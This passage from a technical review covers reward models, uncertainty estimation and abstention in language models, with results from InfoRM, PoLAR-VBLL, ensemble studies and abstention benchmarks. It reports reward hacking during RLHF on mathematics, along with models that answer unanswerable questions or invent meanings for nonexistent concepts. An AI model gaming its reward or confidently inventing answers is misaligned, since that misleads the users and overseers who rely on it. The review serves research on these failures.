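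GPT-4 also judged the comparisons used to calculate the win rates, so a bias towards certain styles could affect both kinds of result. Miao and colleagues noted in 2024 that the wording of the prompt influences GPT-4's judgements.

### A failure on mathematics

InfoRM did badly on one of the two tasks in the clearest independent test. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, where they could check the final answers. The table gives the share of problems each language model solved.

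| Training | Familiar problem sets | Other problem sets |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Standard reward model | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| InfoRM | 48.0% | 49.9% |

During training with InfoRM, the predicted reward and the true accuracy diverged sharply, which is the usual sign of reward hacking. This would have been hard to predict from the reward model's accuracy on familiar pairs, which was 66.1%, compared with 67.9% for the standard reward model. The divergence may have occurred because compression discarded small details, such as a single digit that distinguishes a correct solution from an incorrect one.

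InfoRM did better on dialogue. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred training answers and 20% of rejected ones, so the reward models could learn to favour the phrase. On familiar test sets with the phrase added at random, accuracy fell by 11.4 percentage points for the standard model and 4.0 for InfoRM. It fell by 1.7 points for Yang and colleagues' own model, which separates features that affect quality from those that do not. Because they had an interest in a rival method, they may have tuned InfoRM less carefully than its inventors would have. They did not run the outlier detector, so it is unknown whether it would have caught the failure on mathematics.

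Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* that a bottleneck cannot guarantee the removal of a particular bias, because its objective does not specify which bias to remove. If people choose the longer answer 70% of the time, length alone provides 0.08 nats of information about the label, so training can favour keeping that information. InfoRM did lead to shorter answers in Miao and colleagues' experiments, so the penalty can reduce length bias without removing it. Li and colleagues instead penalise the information that the predictions carry about a named attribute such as length, which requires knowing the bias in advance.

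Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) likewise object in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* that bottleneck methods do not explicitly identify which features are relevant. Their reward model, trained with a version of the ELBO, has a latent variable for each answer and another for the final-layer weights that all answers share. It can therefore represent uncertainty about those weights, whereas the noise in InfoRM's code is separate for each answer.

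### Distance and confidence

A reward model can be most confident about the answers that the distance measure marks as unfamiliar. Suppose the reward equals a one-dimensional code, and familiar answers have codes from a standard Gaussian. An answer with code 6 is extremely unfamiliar, yet the model gives it a 99.8% probability of beating an answer with code 0. A distance penalty with γ = 0.1 only lowers its score from 6 to 5.4, so training would still favour it. In this example, the penalty stops the drift towards such answers only if γ is greater than 1, the rate at which the reward rises with distance.

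The InfoRM experiments measured accuracy, win rates and outliers, but not calibration, which researchers have tested in other reward models. *WildReward* (2026) fitted a rescaling of the score difference between two answers on half of a benchmark and checked it on the other half, where the calibration error was below 3%. Discarding pairs with small score differences made the remaining predictions more accurate, as an abstaining system requires. But both halves came from the same benchmark, so the test does not cover answers from a language model that has learned to exploit the reward model.

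Calibration can worsen when the source of the answers changes. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) studied process reward models, which estimate partway through a solution how likely it is to succeed. The models overestimated this likelihood, especially when weaker language models wrote the solutions or the problems were harder. Recalibration largely removed the bias. A comparable test for InfoRM would compare its predicted preferences with human choices at several points during reinforcement learning, including after reward hacking begins.

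## Language models: variational fine-tuning, disagreement and abstention

A language model also needs a measure of its own uncertainty to abstain. Variational methods can provide one by placing a distribution over a small share of the model's weights. In a 2026 study, this made a fine-tuned model much better calibrated on unfamiliar science questions, but the study used the ordinary ELBO and did not measure abstention. Other evaluations found that even current models often answer questions that have no right answer, and that a model can refuse often without choosing well which questions to refuse.

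### Distributions over a few of the weights

Most variational methods cannot handle billions of weights, so researchers apply them during fine-tuning, when only a small part of the model changes. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some layers. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-8 addition is the product of a 4,096 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 4,096 matrix, so training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. BLoB, a variational version of LoRA, learns a mean and a variance for the added weights. To answer a question, it samples several sets of these weights, runs the whole model once for each set, and averages the predictions.

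This averaging improves calibration but lowers accuracy somewhat. Xiang, Li and Lu (2026), in *Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters*, report results for BLoB on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. With Llama-2-7B, using only the mean weights gave 70.9% accuracy and a calibration error of 20.6%. Averaging over ten samples lowered the error to 9.4% and the accuracy to 69.1%.

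Their own method, PoLAR-VBLL, places a distribution only on the last layer. The model processes a question once to produce features φ(x), and the last layer gives each answer option c the score θ_c·φ(x). The weights θ_c are Gaussian with mean μ_c and covariance S_c, so the score has variance φ(x)ᵀS_cφ(x). Sampling only the last layer takes little compute. In a timing test on the easier ARC science questions (ARC-Easy), PoLAR-VBLL took 12 seconds, compared with 8 for ordinary fine-tuning and 89 for BLoB.

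An unfamiliar question can raise this variance only if its features are unusual, so feature collapse is a risk here too. Xiang and colleagues argue that LoRA makes collapse worse because its additions to the weights use few of the available directions. They measure this by stable rank, roughly the number of directions in which a matrix has a strong effect. It averaged 1.53 for LoRA and 2.86 for PoLAR, which keeps the directions at right angles to one another. But the original weights still contribute to the features, so an addition that uses few directions does not necessarily collapse them. On chemistry questions, switching to PoLAR without a distribution over weights lowered calibration error only from 28.7% to 26.3%.

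### An approximation that narrows the last layer

Training maximises the ordinary ELBO, with no extra mutual-information term. One part of the ELBO has no closed form, so Xiang and colleagues replace it with a bound. They show that after the first 50 steps the bound stays within 0.35 of a sampled estimate of the loss, when the loss itself was between about 28 and 51.

A close bound can still give the wrong variances. Setting the derivative of their objective with respect to S_c to zero gives

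S_c⁻¹ = I/σ² + Σₙ pₙ φ(xₙ)φ(xₙ)ᵀ

where σ² is the prior variance and pₙ is the probability of option c for training example n. The curvature of the exact likelihood has pₙ(1 − pₙ) in place of pₙ. If the model gives an option a probability of 0.9, the bound therefore adds 0.9 to the precision along that example's features, ten times the 0.09 that the likelihood supports. The result is variance collapse along familiar feature directions, even though S_c can represent correlations between features.

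An optional final step, a Laplace approximation, probably corrects much of this by recomputing the covariance from the curvature of the exact posterior at the trained mean. This step lowered calibration error on all six familiar test sets and all four shifted ones. However, the implementation notes describe a diagonal approximation, which would discard the correlations that the variational stage learned. As in the two-weight regression, that could make the model overconfident about new combinations of familiar features.

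### From OpenBookQA to chemistry and physics

To test performance on unfamiliar questions, Xiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on OpenBookQA (OBQA), a set of elementary science questions. They then tested it on ARC-Easy, the harder ARC-Challenge, and chemistry and physics questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. The table gives calibration errors in per cent.

| Method | OBQA (familiar) | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | Chemistry | Physics |
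|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, then Laplace | 7.4 | 5.1 | 5.9 | 11.7 | 13.0 |
| BLoB | 5.3 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 13.2 | 11.3 |
| PoLAR, then Laplace on the last layer | 6.2 | 7.3 | 9.5 | 14.9 | 13.8 |
| PoLAR-VBLL without Laplace | 3.0 | 4.1 | 7.7 | 15.1 | 15.6 |
| PoLAR-VBLL | 2.3 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 10.3 | 11.1 |

Ordinary fine-tuning had errors of 28.7% on chemistry and 37.0% on physics, so every method in the table is a large improvement. On chemistry, ordinary fine-tuning had a negative log-likelihood of 1.75, worse than the 1.39 a model would get by giving four options equal probability. PoLAR-VBLL scored 1.16. It was also the most accurate method on all four shifted sets, with 81.1% on ARC-Challenge (compared with 79.3% for ordinary fine-tuning), 85.9% on ARC-Easy (85.7%), 49.3% on chemistry (48.0%) and 48.9% on physics (43.3%).

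The evidence for the variational stage itself is weaker. Xiang and colleagues write that variational training without the Laplace step was better calibrated on every data set than ordinary training followed by a Laplace approximation of the last layer, but their table contradicts this for chemistry and physics. On these larger shifts, most of the advantage appeared only after the Laplace step. Plain LoRA with a Laplace approximation came within two percentage points of the full method on both subjects.

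These shifts cover only a small part of the inputs a deployed system receives. All four test sets consist of science questions with a correct option on the list, as in training. Users also ask open-ended questions, leave out necessary facts, and mention things that do not exist. The model's probabilities over the listed options sum to 1, so it cannot assign any probability to none of them being right.

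Calibration error also does not show whether the model can choose which questions to answer. Judging that requires either the error rate among the answers the model keeps or an AUROC, and the study reports neither.

### Why disagreement can fade as models grow

A system with a distribution over weights could abstain when networks sampled from it disagree. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) argues that this disagreement may shrink in large models because a large network behaves like an average of many smaller ones.

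The argument starts with explicit ensembles. In the earlier example, where half the networks give "cat" a probability of 0.99 and half give it 0.01, the disagreement is 0.64 nats. Suppose each of several larger models averages the predictions of M networks drawn at random. As M grows, every average approaches 0.5, so the larger models agree with one another although the networks inside them still disagree.

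The chain rule of mutual information accounts for where the disagreement goes:

total disagreement = disagreement between the larger models + average disagreement within them

If there are many larger models, the total stays at 0.64 nats. The following values come from working through the example:

| Networks in each larger model | Disagreement between larger models (nats) | Disagreement within them (nats) |
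|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.63 |

A system that receives only the predictions of the larger models can measure only the disagreement between them. If it escalates when the disagreement exceeds 0.3 nats, it escalates the image with M = 2 but accepts it with M = 10. The entropy of the overall prediction stays at 0.69 nats as M changes, so a rule based on entropy would still work.

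Kirsch checked this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, grouped into larger models of up to 12 networks each. Disagreement on house numbers shrank as the groups grew, and detection got slightly worse. This is a direct consequence of averaging. Whether one wide network also acts as an average of smaller ones is a hypothesis, which Kirsch tested by training ensembles of ten simple networks on MNIST digits and increasing their width up to 128-fold:

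| Width | Disagreement on digits | Disagreement on clothing | AUROC for clothing, disagreement | AUROC for clothing, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 | 0.833 |
| ×8 | 0.018 | 0.162 | 0.842 | 0.847 |
| ×128 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 | 0.851 |

Disagreement on clothing fell by half, but disagreement on digits fell by three quarters, so detection improved slightly. The danger here is keeping an old threshold, since a threshold of 0.15 would flag the average clothing image with the narrow networks but accept it with the wide ones. An operator who switches to a larger model would need to reset the threshold on familiar data. That may not always be enough. Kirsch cites work by Fellaji and Pennerath in which detection became significantly worse for similar networks trained on CIFAR-10.

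Kirsch looked for hidden disagreement in a single wide network by extracting ten sub-networks, each with different weights switched off. They recovered most of the disagreement of an ensemble of separately trained networks. This fits the hypothesis but does not prove it, since the extraction also rewarded the sub-networks for using different weights. The sub-networks' entropy was a worse detector than the original network's.

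Kirsch also appeals to the theory of infinitely wide networks, arguing that training leads them all to the same function. That is true only if the networks start with the same outputs. With ordinary random initialisation, they can still disagree away from the training data.

Kirsch did not test language models. If the hypothesis holds for them, sampling only the last layer might miss disagreement that earlier layers have averaged away. Rewarding disagreement on chosen unfamiliar inputs might restore some of it, but this would have the weaknesses already described for such rewards.

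### Whether language models abstain when they should

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of abstention, with 20 data sets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question gives a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks how much to give her, without stating her weight. Others rest on false premises or have no known answer. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training models to reason step by step reduced abstention by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science questions. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old.

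*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that the reasoning models it studied represented internally whether a problem was solvable, but often failed to say when it was not. A better uncertainty estimate would help such a model only if something then used the estimate to withhold the answer.

A high abstention rate can also be misleading. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that do not exist, and models that often abstained on these also tended to abstain more on real ones. The main models invented a meaning in 33.4% of cases, but when asked directly whether the concept existed, they wrongly said it did in only 16.2%.

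In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of abstention in current models on 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research. Each question appeared once with the correct answer among the options and once with a wrong answer in its place. Both versions included an option to abstain. The last column of the table is estimated from their published overall scores.

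| Model | Abstained, correct option present | Abstained, correct option removed | Accuracy when answering, correct option present |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | about 92% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | about 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | about 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | about 59% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | about 58% |

Removing the correct answer from the options raised the abstention rate by only 5 percentage points on average across the eight models tested. Abstention detected questions with no correct option with an AUROC of 0.56 for Astra and 0.51 for Sol.

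Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as false when the correct option is present. That seems too strict, because a model that cannot answer a question should abstain. By the estimate in the table, Astra answered 37% of these questions and got nearly all of them right, which suggests that it was good at selecting questions it could answer. But when the correct option was missing, it picked a wrong one 26% of the time. It therefore seems better at abstaining when it cannot answer a question than when no option is correct. No experts checked the questions, so some of the supposedly wrong options may be right.

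### Instructions to abstain

Changing the prompt can raise abstention sharply. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tests robotic agents on impossible, contradictory or subjective instructions, a defensive prompt raised GPT 5.4 Mini's abstention rate from about 0.12 to 0.82. An operator also needs to know whether the model abstains more when errors are more serious.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. Answering scores better on average than abstaining only if the probability of being right exceeds t = L/(1 + L), so a penalty of 3 corresponds to a threshold of 75%. At that penalty, a model with a 60% chance of being right would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average by answering. Ordinary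 benchmarks set L to zero, so a wrong guess scores no worse than an abstention.

Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were tested on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. All four abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, each scored below zero, so a system that always abstained would have done better.

Smaller open models barely responded to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Even when Moon told the models how likely their answer was to be correct, they scored only 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold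 and 1 means following it exactly. A better-calibrated probability would therefore not have made these models abstain correctly, and something outside the model would have to apply the threshold.

### Repeated answers and trained refusal

Many uncertainty scores for language models need no distribution over weights. The simplest compares repeated answers. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer a question twice and then judge whether the two answers were consistent. If they were not, the system abstained. When the prompt stated the penalty for a wrong answer, this method improved the benchmark score of all four models at every penalty tested. At zero penalty, where abstaining was not allowed, the model instead chose the better of its two answers.

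Semantic entropy extends the idea to more samples. It groups answers that have the same meaning and takes the entropy of the groups' frequencies. For example, if six of ten answers give one date and four give another, the entropy is 0.67 nats. If all ten give the same date in different words, the entropy is zero.

Both scores measure the variation in one model's answers, which can remain even if separately trained models agree. They work well when a model guesses differently each time. If a model spreads its guesses evenly over ten wrong answers, two samples match only 10% of the time. But if it gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, two samples both give that answer 81% of the time, and the system accepts it. The system can also reject correct answers when a question has several, because the model may give a different one each time.

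One can also ask the model whether its answer is correct and take the probability of "yes". Moon recalibrated this probability on labelled questions and applied the threshold outside the model, so a higher threshold could never lead to more answers. When the labels came from the same questions used for testing, this method clearly beat the instruction to abstain at a threshold of 50%. When the labels came from TriviaQA and the test questions from PopQA, another set of factual questions, it did worse than the instruction at 75%. Calibration on familiar questions did not transfer reliably even between two sets of short factual questions.

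Training a model to refuse has similar limits. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to decide whether to answer according to a stated threshold, but the model did not consistently follow thresholds absent from training, and it stopped abstaining when the prompt had one extra line. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compares reinforcement learning of this kind with a separate selector that decides whether to show an unchanged model's answer. The selector produced the clearest gain. On TriviaQA, the system answered more questions with the selector than with a calibrated confidence filter, and a smaller share of the answers shown were wrong.

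### A direct test of an information term

None of these language-model studies both adds a mutual-information term and measures abstention on unanswerable questions. The closest evidence is McNamara's bottleneck test, in which the penalty improved calibration but weakened detection of unfamiliar questions. InfoRM applied its penalty to a reward model, not to the model that generates the answers.

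A direct test could fine-tune several versions of one language model on the same questions, changing only the information term. Some versions would use different KL weights for a distribution over the last layer, while others would penalise or reward the information that an internal code holds about the question. Each version would need several training runs, because McNamara's single runs left the size of the effect uncertain.

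For the last layer, theory gives a prediction to check. With a KL weight of b, the formula for the covariance becomes

S_c⁻¹ = I/σ² + (1/b) Σₙ pₙ φ(xₙ)φ(xₙ)ᵀ

Lowering b acts as an information reward and narrows the distribution along feature directions that appear in the training data. Directions that never appear keep the prior variance σ². If the features stay fixed, a full covariance should therefore preserve the uncertainty about a question whose features point in a new direction. A diagonal covariance could lose that uncertainty when the new direction combines familiar features. Comparing the two would show whether the reward causes harm on its own or only when the approximation ignores correlations.

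The test set should include familiar questions, answerable questions from other fields, and paired versions of questions with and without the correct option. The information weight should be chosen without using the unfamiliar questions. The threshold should accept 95% of the familiar questions that the model answers correctly. The main results would be the share of unanswerable questions accepted and the error rate among all answers given. With 1,000 unanswerable questions, an acceptance rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, compared with about 7 points for 194 questions.

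Each version should also be compared with ordinary prediction entropy and with semantic entropy from ten sampled answers. An information term would be worth adding if it let the system answer as many questions as it does using the best of these scores, but with fewer errors, including on kinds of question not used in training.
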